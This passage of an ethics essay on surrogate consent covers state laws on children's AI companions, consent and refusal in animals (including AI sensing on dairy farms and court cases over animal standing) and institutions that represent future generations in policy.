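| Memory of earlier chats | Off unless a parent turns it on, with some leeway from age 16 | No use of personal matters from earlier sessions or more than 12 hours ago |
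| Time | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes it | No set limit |
| Acting as a friend | Reasonable measures to stop claims of being human or having a special relationship with the child | No suggestion of being human or having a personal relationship |
| Flattery | Reasonable measures against excessive praise | Banned |

California lets parents adjust the memory and time limits but not the rules on what the chatbot may say. It also bars companies from using a child's chat data beyond what the service, safety and legal compliance require, and it makes no general exception for parental consent. That seems to rule out training an unrelated model on the boy's conversations. New York makes no exception for parental consent either, and it voids any contract term that waives a company's liability under the law.

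Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards, and warns that blanket bans cut children off from useful tools. New York's law is more open to this criticism than California's. A policy analyst quoted in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) also found several of the New York law's categories too vague to show where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins.

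New York's approach is defensible for a nine-year-old, because neither he nor his parents can easily tell when friendliness becomes manipulation. It is much harder to defend for a 17-year-old girl, who may be able to consent to surgery but whose chatbot is not allowed to remember what was worrying her yesterday. California at least relaxes a few rules at 16. A better law would keep the bans on manipulation for every minor and give older teenagers more say over what a chatbot remembers and the time they spend with it.

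If the boy lives in New York, his companion will have to stop acting as his friend on 1 January and will no longer be able to bring up what he told it the week before. His parents cannot prevent this, but they can explain it to him beforehand, so he does not think his friend has turned cold because of something he said.

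## Animals, their guardians and their signs of refusal

Unlike the boy, whose parents can explain to him why his companion has changed and who can one day tell them whether they chose well, the dairy cow can only show what she wants now. Nobody can explain the milking system to her, and she can never look back on what the farmer decided for her.

### Owners and committees

The law usually leaves consent to an animal's owner. A vet needs the owner's permission to operate on a dog, much as a garage needs a car owner's permission to repair a car. Cruelty laws limit what owners may do, but generally don't require them to choose what is best for the animal.

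Janssens (2024) points out in *What Would Miffy Do?* that owners' interests can lead to too little treatment or too much. Someone may refuse an expensive treatment that would help an ordinary pet but keep treating a valuable pedigree animal for too long. A devoted owner may keep a suffering cat alive, or have it put down early because watching it suffer is unbearable. The dairy farmer's conflict is more direct, since the farm's income depends on the cow's milk.

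In research, a committee decides whether an animal experiment may go ahead. Dutch committees, on which Janssens sat for many years, weigh the experiment's expected benefits to science and society against the animals' suffering. Neither the committee nor anyone else consents on the animals' behalf. If an animal belongs to someone outside the institute, that owner must also agree, so a pet, unlike a laboratory rat, has someone who can keep it out of a study.

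According to *A Belmont Report for Animals?* (2019), US committees try to reduce the harm in each proposed animal experiment but have no clear framework for rejecting one whose harms outweigh its benefits. They rarely reject a proposal outright. Such committees approved chimpanzee research that an Institute of Medicine panel later found largely unnecessary. The Animal Welfare Act excludes most of the animals used in research, including the usual laboratory rats and mice, though other federal guidelines cover all vertebrates.

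### Whether anyone can consent for an animal

A dog that runs to the door at the word "walk" seems to be agreeing to something. Pepper and Healey, in *Interspecies Justice*, deny that this is consent:

1. To consent is to waive a right on purpose, and so to give someone else permission.
2. Only someone who knows that they have the right, and that they can waive it, can do this.
3. Animals almost certainly have no concept of a right or a permission.
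4. Therefore they cannot consent, even to things they understand perfectly well.

A dog knows what a walk is and wants one, but wanting something is different from consenting to it. For example, a patient may want an operation and still refuse it for religious reasons, and the surgeon must then not operate.

Janssens recommends that a surrogate deciding whether to consent for an animal ask what the animal would do if she fully understood the request and its consequences for herself and others. This is close to substituted judgment, though substituted judgment itself does not fit a cow, who has never had the capacity it assumes and never will. In one example, researchers need a hundred rabbits to develop a vaccine against a deadly rabbit disease. Janssens thinks a rabbit might agree if the risk were low, the experiment short and her life afterwards long and peaceful, but would probably refuse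 painful tests that ended in her death.

This has the same problem as the Saikewicz case, only worse. A rabbit who understood vaccines and cared about rabbits she would never meet would be very different from the one in the cage. Janssens accepts that nobody can know how altruistic a particular animal would be, so whoever imagines the rabbit's choice has to decide how altruistic she would be.

The more useful part of the proposal describes a good surrogate as someone independent who knows both the individual animal and her species, or two people who have this knowledge between them. They could judge what is best for her and notice what she accepts and resists. For an animal, surrogate consent can mean little more than that someone responsible for her interests gives permission, within limits set by her own refusals.

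### How much a refusal should count

In *Is There a Role for Assent or Dissent in Animal Research?*, Kantin and Wendler (2015) gave two reasons to heed an animal's refusal. The first is welfare. Resistance is often a sign of distress, and force tends to make the distress worse, so researchers should at least consider dissent from any animal. The second is agency, an animal's ability to direct its own life. They thought at least chimpanzees have this ability, and that researchers should respect such animals' dissent and seek their assent where possible.

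Animals often resist what would help them and cooperate with what will harm them. Janssens imagines a chimpanzee that fights off an injection of painkiller, and another that happily performs tasks for treats, not knowing that the researchers will kill it to study its brain. The second case is more serious, because an animal's cooperation is evidence only about the part of the experiment it can foresee.

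This is a good reason not to treat an animal's cooperation as permission. It is a weaker reason to ignore its refusal, because an animal, like a dementia patient in research, loses nothing when researchers needlessly stop a procedure that was not meant to help it.

*A New Strategy for Animal Research* (Johnson, 2023) describes three ways to respond to an animal's dissent: override it, train the animal so that it no longer resists, or redesign the research. Researchers at Emory University chose redesign when they scanned the brains of pet dogs, leaving the dogs unrestrained and free to walk out of the scanner. This approach has a scientific as well as a moral justification, because fear changes an animal's physiology. For example, stress can dampen a rodent's response to pain, which could spoil a painkiller trial.

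Training animals to cooperate is more doubtful. Laboratories teach monkeys to hold out an arm for a needle in return for a reward, and *The Emergence and Development of Animal Research Ethics* reports the objection that this merely manipulates them. The training probably spares the monkey some fear, which is worthwhile, but a monkey that holds out its arm for a treat has not agreed to the experiment. *Toward an integrated ethical review process* proposes that reviewers consider whether an animal can withdraw from a procedure, and the psychological harm of overriding its refusal, even for its own good.

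Pepper and Healey go further than Kantin and Wendler. They hold that an animal has a right to decide a matter if it has a strong enough interest in controlling that part of its life and understands what is at stake. Many animals meet both conditions for everyday matters, such as whether to play or be stroked. In those matters, a human may not overrule the animal's choice, even for its own good.

Their main example is Hubert, a stray cat in a Canadian winter. A man called Dan invites him indoors, but Hubert sometimes prefers to sit in the snow. Dan must let him, even though he might get frostbite or be hit by a car. But if a deadly virus is spreading among the local cats, Dan may catch Hubert and have him vaccinated, because Hubert cannot understand the reason for the vaccination.

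It is hard to see why Hubert has authority in the first case but not in the second, since he presumably understands the risk of being run over little better than he understands viruses. Pepper and Healey reply that the dangers of the street are part of his daily life and that Dan has no good reason to doubt his judgment. Their reply is convincing about the cold, which Hubert can feel, but less convincing about cars. If ignorance of a serious risk always removes an animal's authority, the right may cover only choices where little is at stake. But such choices fill most of an animal's day, so even this reduced right would change a great deal on a farm.

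Pepper and Healey also hold that an animal's assent counts only if the animal understands what it is being offered, has a real opportunity to refuse, and is not acting under threat of violence or deprivation. The evidence of assent must be stronger when more is at stake. Tolerating a hand on its back may be enough to show that an animal assents to being stroked, but not to being ridden or put to work.

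### Trustees who also own the fence

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that domesticated animals, because of their relationship with humans, belong to our political communities and should count as citizens. They draw on "dependent agency", the idea from disability theory that someone can direct her own life with the help of people she trusts, as in supported decision-making. People who live with animals could give them this help as trustees, by learning to read them, giving them real choices and speaking up for the preferences they discover.

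Pepper and Healey object that Donaldson and Kymlicka say too little about what interests animals have in controlling their lives and what duties follow. That gap could be filled, but an objection about power is harder to answer. The person who interprets the animal's signs also controls its food and where it can go, and humans bred it to depend on them. Healey and Pepper (2025), in *Pets, Power and Legitimacy*, argue that human power over pets is illegitimate even when the owner is kind. Allen and von Essen, in *Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination*, want to keep the community that humans and animals share but free animals from domination within it.

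It is hard to say how a cow could be free from domination when she cannot sue her trustee or vote for another. Some human will have power over her, because she could not simply be turned loose. The best available check on that power is probably a second human whose job is to challenge the trustee.

### Human research ethics applied to animals

The Belmont Report of 1979 set out the principles behind US rules on human research. *A Belmont Report for Animals?* asks what would follow if the same principles covered animals:

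1. Research rules give special protection to people who cannot consent, because they cannot protect their own interests.
2. Animals cannot do so either, and captivity makes them more vulnerable still.
3. Their interests deserve roughly the same weight as similar human interests.
4. Therefore the limit on risk should be at least as low for animals as it is for children.

Research might be permissible if it could benefit the individual animal, she did not dissent, and a surrogate with no conflict of interest agreed. Very little other research would be permissible. An animal's failure to resist would not be enough, because captive animals may learn to hide their objections.

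The argument depends most on its third premise, which the paper openly assumes. Anyone who thinks a child's life matters more than a mouse's will reject that premise, and with it the conclusion, which would end most animal experiments. Even if the premise is right, the conclusion may be too strict. Litton defended low-risk research on children by arguing that it leaves every child better off than a ban would. A similar argument could support taking blood from rabbits to develop a vaccine for rabbits, but not giving mice cancer to treat people, because mice would get none of the benefit.

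Opinion is divided on great apes, for which the case for protection is strongest. *Should biomedical research with great apes be restricted?* reviewed 60 articles, of which 25 argued for a total ban, 13 for protections like those for humans who cannot consent, eight for weaker protections, and 14 against restrictions.

### Who may go to court for an animal

A surrogate may have to oppose the animal's owner, and courts have mostly refused to hear anyone who tries. The best-known attempt concerned Naruto, a crested macaque in Indonesia who took pictures of himself with a photographer's camera. The campaign group PETA sued the photographer for infringing Naruto's copyright, claiming to be Naruto's "next friend", someone who brings a case for a party unable to bring it.

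In 2018, a US federal appeals court ruled that PETA could not act as Naruto's next friend. A next friend normally needs a significant relationship with the party, and PETA was no closer to Naruto than to any other animal. The court also held that Congress has authorised next friends for children, incompetent people and prisoners, but not for animals. The case could continue without a next friend because, under an earlier ruling about whales and dolphins, an animal can have a dispute that the Constitution allows federal courts to hear. Naruto lost because the Copyright Act does not say that animals may sue.

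The relationship requirement exists to stop campaigners from using someone else's case for their own cause, and PETA's conduct showed why that matters. Before the ruling, PETA reached a settlement with the photographer that did not include Naruto as a party. The photographer promised a quarter of his future income from the pictures to charities protecting macaques.

Happy, an Asian elephant, had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years when the Nonhuman Rights Project asked New York's highest court to move her to a sanctuary. The group relied on habeas corpus, the procedure by which a prisoner challenges unlawful detention. The court refused in 2022 by five votes to two (Dhanis and Nerozzi, 2022). In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, DiFiore (2022) wrote for the majority that habeas corpus protects humans because they are human, however intelligent an elephant may be, and that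 legal persons can usually bear duties, which animals cannot. The majority also objected that the group wanted to move Happy from one form of captivity to another, not to free her. It added that a ruling in her favour would threaten farming, medical research and pet ownership, and would leave unclear which species qualified and who could sue for them.

The argument from duties is weak, since a newborn baby has no duties either. DiFiore pointed out that humans as a species can accept duties, but it is strange for one individual's liberty to depend on what others of its kind can do. The practical worry is more serious. The group's experts described elephants in general and did not comment on Happy's circumstances, while the zoo's chief vet warned that moving her would cause "substantial stress". A guardian would have had to investigate whether she was better off moving or staying. Habeas corpus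 only tests whether a detention is lawful, so it was a poor way to find out.

Petitions for other elephants have also failed so far. In October 2026 a Pennsylvania appeals court rejected one for five elephants, in a ruling that sets no precedent. Kunselman (2026) wrote in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh* that "chattels have no right to the Great Writ" (habeas corpus). The state's general definition of a person, however, includes corporations and trusts.

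In January 2026, a Hawaiʻi appeals court ruled against Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026), Fahey, a former judge of New York's highest court, urged the Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to side with the elephants. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Hawaii Supreme Court Hearing* dates the argument to 9 November. The court was still considering the case the next day, according to *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity* (Angarone, 2026).

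Since 2016, Connecticut judges have been able to appoint a lawyer or supervised law student as an advocate in cases about the welfare or custody of a dog or cat, without having to declare the animal a person. The law does not cover other animals, such as cows. The advocate can gather information and make recommendations but cannot decide anything, and formally represents "the interests of justice" instead of the animal. The judge picks the advocate, so a campaign group cannot appoint itself.

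### How to ask an animal

Whoever represents an animal needs evidence of what she wants. The simplest way to get it is a choice test, in which researchers give the animal two options and record which one she takes. The test ranks the options but doesn't measure how much she cares, and a cow that lies on sand instead of concrete may dislike both.

Effort tests also measure how hard an animal will work to get what it wants. In 2001 Georgia Mason and two colleagues reported in *Nature* on 16 farmed mink that could enter seven extra compartments. One held a pool of water, one was empty, and the others offered things such as a second nest, toys and a tunnel. The researchers weighted the doors by up to 1.25 kilograms. The mink valued the pool most. When the researchers shut them out of it for a day, their cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by about a third, much as it did when they went without food.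 The mink came from a long line of caged animals, and a lifetime without swimming had not removed their wish to swim.

Marina von Keyserlingk and colleagues used a similar method with dairy cows in 2017. The cows pushed as much weight on a gate to reach pasture as to reach fresh feed after milking. This is good evidence that pasture matters to cows, because feed is a comparison anyone can understand.

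Such tests have limits. Animals choose by what they can see, smell or remember, so they may pick rich food that later makes them ill. The experimenter also decides what is on offer, so a test of two kinds of flooring cannot show whether a cow would rather be outside.

### What AI can detect

Sensors could collect this evidence throughout an animal's life, not just in occasional experiments. Collars on dairy cows already measure movement and rumination (chewing the cud). A cow moves more when she is in heat and ruminates less when she is ill, so the collars can detect heat and warn of illness. Developers can check these readings against hormone tests or a vet's examination.

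Emotions are harder to check. Elodie Briefer and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on 7,414 calls from 411 pigs, and it classified about 92% of calls correctly as positive or negative. They labelled the calls by situation, so calls from suckling piglets counted as positive and calls during castration as negative. Those labels are very plausible, but the 92% measures how often the network's answers matched them. It is less clear how well the network would classify calls from mixed or unfamiliar situations, where a farmer would most need help. A network can also learn to recognise the acoustics of a particular barn.

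Marcelo Feighelstein and colleagues (2022) tested AI on photographs of 29 cats before and after they were spayed. The AI distinguished painful from pain-free faces about 72% of the time. Surgery is an independent reason to expect pain, so the pain labels on the photographs are more trustworthy than guesses from the cats' faces. But the recent anaesthetic may also have changed how the cats looked.

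Even a fairly accurate pain detector can be hard to use. Suppose five cows in a herd of 100 are in pain. A system detects four of them and wrongly flags 20% of the other 95. The farmer gets 23 alerts, 19 of them false, and may soon stop checking them.

Even with a perfect measure of a cow's pain, a surrogate would still lack most of what they need to know, including what the cow would choose if she had other options and whether she is calm because she is content or because she has given up. Rewarding farms for low distress scores is also risky, because the cheapest way to improve a score might be to sell the cows that show distress.

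### The dairy cow

The farmer and the manufacturer set the targets for the system that controls the cow's feed, milking and movement, and these are likely to include more milk for less feed and labour. Such targets are good for her up to a point, because a lame or infected cow gives less milk and detecting her illness early helps to meet them. Her interests conflict with the farm's when her comfort costs money, as with access to pasture, or when her yield falls and it becomes cheaper to replace her.

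The farmer agreed to the system by buying it, but nobody agreed to it as the animal's surrogate, with a duty to consider what was good for her apart from what was good for the farm.

A cow can walk up to a milking robot or hang back, but cows go largely for the feed it dispenses, and some barns have one-way gates that keep a cow from her main feed until she has been milked. Under Pepper and Healey's conditions, a cow has not validly assented if she enters because she will otherwise go hungry. A small extra treat in the robot would be less of a problem, provided she could eat properly without it.

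When a cow hangs back from the milking robot, somebody has to work out why. Her feet may hurt, the robot may have hurt her last time, a dominant cow may be blocking the entrance, or she may simply not be hungry. Her collar and the cameras could help tell these causes apart. A system designed to respect refusal would alert a person to look for the cause, and would never cut her feed to change her mind. If it were designed only for efficiency, it would treat each refusal as a delay and might tighten the gates.

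The farmer could not let her refuse milking indefinitely, because a cow in full milk that goes unmilked will be in pain and may get an infection. Bringing her in would then be like vaccinating Hubert, done for her own good even though she cannot understand why. But this justifies only the milking she needs, so if she turns away from an extra milking meant to increase yield, the system should let her go.

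Larger choices should involve someone other than the farmer. An independent vet could see the refusal records, open a gate to pasture to find out how often the cow used it, and require changes if the same problem kept happening. The farm would probably lose some income, and shoppers might pay more for milk.

The cow's clearest refusal may be to losing her calf, which has nothing to do with the robot. Dairy farms usually take calves away soon after birth, and Janssens describes cows that howl, attack the farmer and run after the truck. People can interpret this without AI, and unlike a needed milking, the separation mainly benefits the farm. Some dairy farms already keep cows and calves together for weeks or months, and sell less milk as a result.

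## Future generations and representation without consent

Where a government builds sea defences today will affect where people born in 2100 live and how often their homes flood. Those people cannot signal refusal, even in the way a cow can by hanging back from a milking robot. Nor can they authorise a representative, instruct that person, or dismiss them for doing the job badly. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, points out that they also lack the informal protection of public argument. They cannot, for example, write to a newspaper this year to complain that a minister has misunderstood them.

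English law allows consent on behalf of unborn people in one narrow setting. Under the Variation of Trusts Act 1958, a court can approve a change to a family trust for beneficiaries who have not been born, provided the change benefits them. This works because the trust already defines their share. Nothing comparable defines what a government planning a sea wall owes to people living in 2100. The government's decision may even affect who is born by then.

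### How a policy can decide who exists

Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm. If your parents had conceived a child a month later, they would have had somebody else. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that large policies change whom people meet and when they have children, and doubted that many of us would exist if nobody had invented railways. Parfit called the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem. For a low-lying city, it runs as follows:

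1. The government can protect the city with a cheap wall, or move its residents inland over several decades at much greater cost.
2. Either policy changes who has children with whom, and when. By 2100, the babies born under one policy would be different people from those born under the other.
3. Suppose the people behind the cheap wall suffer regular floods, but their lives are still well worth living.
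4. If the government had moved the city, these people would never have existed.
5. Therefore the cheap wall has not made any of them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

If a choice can only be wrong by making someone worse off, the cheap wall does not wrong anyone born in 2100. Parfit thought that a choice could be wrong even if it made no one worse off. He proposed that, if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live have worse lives than the people who would have lived instead. This principle does not cover policies that change how many people there will be, and Parfit never found one for those cases that satisfied him.

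The problem is especially awkward for a surrogate, who is supposed to act for someone. The daughter can ask whether the camera is better or worse for her mother, but a surrogate for people born in 2100 cannot ask which policy is better for them, because different people would be born under each policy. The surrogate cannot rely on their later gratitude either. Parfit considered whether people who owed their lives to a harmful policy would waive any right they had against it. They might well be glad to be alive, but that would not mean they had permitted the policy.

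The philosopher Jeffrey Reiman, on whose work Setälä draws, based the claims of future people on their position instead of their identity. People who did not know which generation they belonged to, or who they would turn out to be, would want protection for whoever ends up living behind the wall. Building codes similarly protect the future tenants of a flat, whoever they are. The comparison is not exact, because the tenants would have existed without the building. Still, Reiman's approach gives a surrogate the workable job of defending interests that anyone living behind the wall would have, such as a dry home and clean water.

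A critic could object that this still does not identify anyone whom the cheap wall made worse off. But the critic must then accept that a government wrongs nobody by leaving future people a ruined coast, as long as its policy also changes which people are born. It is easier to believe that we can wrong people without making them worse off.

### Whether hypothetical acceptance can replace consent

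Byskov and Hyams, in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, a 2022 paper from the University of Warwick, looked for a substitute for the approval that future people cannot give. Their argument runs:

1. Someone who claims to represent a group normally succeeds only if its members accept the claim.
2. Future people can neither accept nor reject it.
3. When acceptance is impossible, a weaker test is reasonable. A relative may consent for an unconscious patient, for example, by asking what the patient would have agreed to.
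4. Therefore a legitimate representative of future people is someone whose representation they would approve of if they could.

The medical comparison in the third premise is weak. Relatives can remember what an unconscious patient valued, but people who will be born in 2100 have not yet valued anything. Even Joseph Saikewicz, who had never had capacity, could show fear, which they cannot. Byskov and Hyams also restate the relative's question as what the patient would consider to be in her own best interests, which blurs substituted judgment and best interests. Only the best interests standard can apply to someone who has never had a view.

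Ronald Dworkin had objected more generally to arguments from hypothetical agreement. If a solution is fair, he argued, saying that people would have agreed to it adds nothing. Byskov and Hyams take no side on this, and they set aside the non-identity problem as irrelevant to their argument.

Suppose one representative of future people persuades a city to build a cheap sea wall, and the people living behind it in 2100 approve, partly because they would not have existed without it. If another representative had persuaded the city to move inland, different people would have lived there and approved of that. Approval that would follow either choice cannot guide the choice, as with deaf children whose parents choose for or against cochlear implants. Byskov and Hyams could reply that future people would judge whether they had been represented fairly, whatever they felt about the result. This seems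 right, but then fairness is the standard, and hypothetical acceptance is only a way of picturing it.

The test may still help to choose between candidates. Byskov and Hyams derive two requirements from it. A representative should have lived with the effects of climate change, or with the hazards it will make worse, and should be motivated to represent future people fairly. Because candidates can fake motivation, they rely on psychological research suggesting that shared experience produces empathy, and that empathy makes people more likely to help. They conclude that representatives should come from communities already suffering from climate change. For the sea defences, this would favour someone whose house has flooded over a professor of hydrology, who could advise the representative.

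The research gives only limited support for this. Some of the cited studies looked at empathy between living people, such as rape victims. Setälä cites other research suggesting that people feel less concern for those who appear only as statistics, as everyone born in 2100 does. A woman whose house has flooded may care a great deal about her neighbours but very little about people born in 2100.

She may also want a wall in front of her own street this winter, paid for with debt that later generations must repay. Byskov and Hyams reply that measures to help today's victims often help later ones too, for example by reducing the poverty that makes people vulnerable. That is often true, but the best place for a wall in 2026 may be a bad one by 2100. A panel that included some flooded residents would be safer than one made up entirely of them.

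### The case that this is not representation

Sceptics can accept the first two premises of that argument without accepting the rest. They can argue that if nobody can reject a claim to speak for future people, whoever makes it is presenting a personal opinion as a mandate. Setälä, who wants future people to have representatives, points out that someone can invoke unborn people to defend a habitable environment, a particular set of cultural values, or even the restoration of an empire, and no one from the future can contradict them.

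Elected politicians have made a similar complaint. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes a member of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, who thought the country's commissioner for future generations had failed to separate facts from moral judgments, "depriving us of our role".

Byskov and Hyams note that political representatives plausibly have a duty to act in children's interests, even though children do not choose them either. But children grow up and can then campaign or sue over what others decided for them, whereas the people who approved a wall will be dead by the time those born in 2100 are old enough to object to it.

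The sceptics are right that a commissioner has no mandate from future people, and so should not have a veto that depends on one. But the office may still be useful. Elected politicians regularly make decisions that affect future people, also without a mandate from them. An official who can demand evidence, time and reasons from those politicians does not need such a mandate, just as a bridge inspector does not need the votes of everyone who will cross the bridge.

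### Misreading future interests and neglecting them

Setälä distinguishes two ways of failing future people. Misrepresentation means misjudging their interests through ignorance or bias, as when a government builds a sea wall because it wrongly assumes that people in 2100 will want to live on the coast. Negligence means giving their interests too little consideration, as when a government expects the wall to fail in 2090 but builds it anyway because it looks good before an election.

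The two failures need different remedies. Better forecasts and open debate among people with different views can correct a misreading, but they may do little about neglect, because a government that does not care about 2100 can ignore a perfect forecast.

Both failures can hide in a single number. Suppose the AI system advising the government estimates that a stronger wall would cost an extra £2 billion now and prevent £10 billion of damage in 2100. Economists usually give later benefits less weight by applying a yearly discount rate, *r*. Over the 74 years from 2026, the calculation is:

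present value = £10 billion / (1 + *r*)⁷⁴

At a discount rate of 3.5%, the benefit is worth about £0.8 billion today, so the stronger wall looks like a waste of money. At 1%, the benefit is worth about £4.8 billion, and the government should build the wall.

The UK Treasury has long used a discount rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years of a project, with lower rates after that. Of this, 2 percentage points reflect the expectation that people will be richer, 1 point reflects the chance that a catastrophe or other upheaval will wipe out the benefit, and 0.5 points reflect a preference for having things sooner. The first two are forecasts and may be wrong. The last gives benefits less weight merely because they come later, and over 74 years it alone would remove about 31% of their value.

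A minister who sees only the advice not to build cannot tell which of these assumptions produced it. The system should therefore show its results at several rates, with the reasons for each.

### Powers to block, delay and advise

Israel gave its Commission for Future Generations an unusually strong role in lawmaking. The 2001 law, translated in the Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* (2016), required parliament's staff to send the commissioner every bill. If he declared a bill particularly relevant to future generations, committee chairs had to invite him to their debates and give him reasonable time to prepare. A summary of his opinion then went to the full parliament with the bill. He could also demand information from ministries, local authorities and state companies, though a minister could withhold it on grounds such as national security.

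The right to preparation time worked as a power to delay. According to NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations*, the World Future Council, a campaigning foundation, argued that it amounted to an informal veto. But the only commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, said he rarely used this power, and then only behind the scenes, because delays risked antagonising everyone.

The commission closed in 2006 after a single term. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development says it was abolished because of its cost and because legislators felt it had too much authority to interfere in their work. Setälä suggests that some of Shoham's views may have clashed with powerful present interests. The politicians whose work the commission could delay also had the power to abolish it.

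*The Hungarian Ombudsman for Future Generations* (Bandi) says the ombudsman has been active since 2008. The first, Sándor Fülöp, led an independent office. He resigned in 2012 after a reform merged the separate ombudsmen's offices and made him a deputy (Hungary's Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, *The Role of the Ombudsman*). The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2024), a human rights organisation, describes the takeover of such institutions as one of the government's first steps in weakening checks on its power.

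Under Hungary's *Act CXI of 2011 on the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, a deputy commissioner monitors how well the state protects future generations' interests and can propose new laws. The deputy can also propose that the commissioner ask the Constitutional Court to review a law, and the commissioner must either do so or explain the refusal in the annual report to Parliament.

This gives Hungary's deputy an indirect way to block legislation, because the court can strike laws down. In 2018, the court rejected a law that would have let people drill wells without a permit, partly because it threatened groundwater that later generations will need. However, Hungary's president, rather than the deputy, referred that law to the court.

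The deputy's future is now uncertain. In April 2026 the opposition Tisza Party won more than two-thirds of the seats in Parliament, enough to change the constitution, according to the European law journal eucrim. That July, the Hungarian Parliament passed a constitutional amendment, *Magyarország Alaptörvényének tizenhetedik módosítása* (2026), in which the new majority declared that it would write a new constitution after wide consultation. The new constitution could restore an independent ombudsman.

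The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies in Wales to pursue sustainable development, and a commissioner advises them and monitors their progress. The commissioner can review a public body's conduct and make recommendations, which the body must take reasonable steps to follow unless it has a good reason not to. But the commissioner cannot stop or delay a project.

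It is hard to tell how much this achieves. In 2019 the Welsh government rejected a motorway near Newport that the commissioner had opposed, but it also cited the cost. The same year, a judge thought the Act's duty was too general and aspirational to support a legal challenge to a school closure. United Nations University's *Meeting the Needs of Future Generations, Part 2*, published in December 2026, reports that the current commissioner, Derek Walker, discussed why the Act's results have been mixed after eleven years. Walker also warned that many similar institutions are under threat, and thought they needed support from several parties and public recognition to survive.

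Governments adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* in September 2024. It sets out principles and defines future generations as those that do not yet exist and will inherit the planet. Governments also took note of a proposal for a special envoy, who would promote long-term thinking but have no power over states. They have not yet funded anyone to promote the declaration's principles.

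*Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) reports that a UN budget committee declined to fund the post in June 2025. The UN's official progress tracker, *Paragraph 32(a)*, describes the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of reforms and the organisation's finances. Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, sees more promise in less visible work, such as a planned network of staff across UN agencies. Governments will review the declaration in 2028.

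In March 2026 the European Commission adopted a strategy on fairness between generations, with a named commissioner responsible for it and a progress report due in early 2028. Its tools include a "Youth Check", which screens major proposals for their effects on young people. This may help today's teenagers, but their interests can differ from those of people born in 2100, for instance over how much debt to leave behind.

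| Institution | Can it block? | Can it delay? | What else can it do? | Which failure does it mainly address? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commission, 2001–2006 | No | Yes, by taking time to prepare an opinion | Demand information and attach opinions to bills | Both |
| Hungary's deputy commissioner, since 2012 | Only through the commissioner and the Constitutional Court | No formal power | Monitor, warn and propose laws | Neglect |
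| Welsh Commissioner, under the 2015 Act | No | No | Review public bodies and make recommendations | Neglect |
| UN special envoy, not yet appointed | No | No | Advise and advocate | Neglect |

Most of these powers are meant to make governments pay attention. They protect less against an official who misreads what future people need. Setälä thinks the best remedy for that is deliberation among people with varied views, and also discusses the political scientist Michael MacKenzie's proposal for a second chamber of randomly selected citizens who could examine and delay all legislation. The Israeli experience suggests that politicians would resist a delay power, though they might find a cross-section of the public harder to dismiss than a single official.

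### Speaking for an imaginary future generation

Researchers in Japan developed a method called Future Design, in which some participants speak for people who do not exist yet. Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues tested it in a laboratory game, described in *Negotiating with the future* (2017). Groups of three chose between two sums to share, initially about $36 and $27. If a group took the larger sum, both options shrank by about $9 for the next group. If every group did so, the fourth would get only $9.

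In some groups, one member had to negotiate on behalf of the later groups. With this spokesperson present, 60% chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% without one.

The effect is large for such a simple change, but the experiment tested only whether a spokesperson reduces neglect of later groups. Everyone knew that those groups would want more money, so the spokesperson could hardly misread their interests. The sums were also small, and a voter facing higher taxes for a sea wall might be harder to persuade. Appointing a spokesperson may also have hinted at what the researchers hoped to see.

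Setälä describes a more realistic trial by Keishiro Hara and colleagues. Residents of Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, discussed policies for 2060. Half played future residents, wearing special clothing for the role, and then negotiated with the others. The exercise changed which policies people favoured and revealed conflicts between present and future interests.

No resident of 2060 could confirm that the role-players had understood them, so the trial does not show that they represented the future accurately. Setälä therefore recommends holding such exercises within a diverse citizens' forum, where other participants can challenge the role-players' claims. The forum should include several representatives of future people, who could first talk among themselves. Inviting children might also prompt concern for later generations, though Setälä sees no guarantee that children think further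 ahead than adults.

### The people born in 2100

The government choosing its sea defences could use all of this, but people born in 2100 would still be in a weaker position than a child or a patient. A child usually has a close relationship with their parents, and a patient may have appointed her own agent, but people born in 2100 have neither. Parliament can appoint a surrogate for them, but Parliament answers to the voters who would pay for the sea wall. A care home would have a similar conflict of interest if it chose who consents to its camera.

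Israel's rules for appointing and removing its commissioner for future generations offer a partial remedy. A panel of three members of parliament and three academics recommended candidates, and only people who had stayed out of party politics for two years were eligible. The commissioner could be removed only for misconduct, a serious conviction or permanent inability to do the job. Parliament could still abolish the post, so a constitutional guarantee would be stronger.

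The surrogate would also have to decide by the best-interests standard, which is fairly clear to apply to flooding, drinking water and crushing debt, but much less so to whether people in 2100 would rather keep an old harbour or live in a safer town inland. Their interests may also conflict, since a wall that protects one city can push water towards villages along the coast. One surrogate could not argue equally hard for both places.

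Feinberg's idea of rights held in trust is more useful where the surrogate cannot know what future people will want. A government should avoid choices that later people could not undo, unless waiting would be worse. It does not have to settle everything about 2100 today. A girl born this year will be 74 then, and she and others born in between can revise the plan. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which covers London's flood defences, already works somewhat like this, with a full review every ten years.

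The rules on risk in research are hard to apply to future generations. A surrogate generally may not expose a child to much risk for other people's benefit, but almost every major policy imposes some risk on later generations, who also inherit the roads, medicines and knowledge it produces. A better limit would bar governments from exposing later people to serious, irreversible threats to their basic needs to save a modest amount now. The non-identity problem does not defeat this limit if the limit protects whoever lives on the coast at the time.

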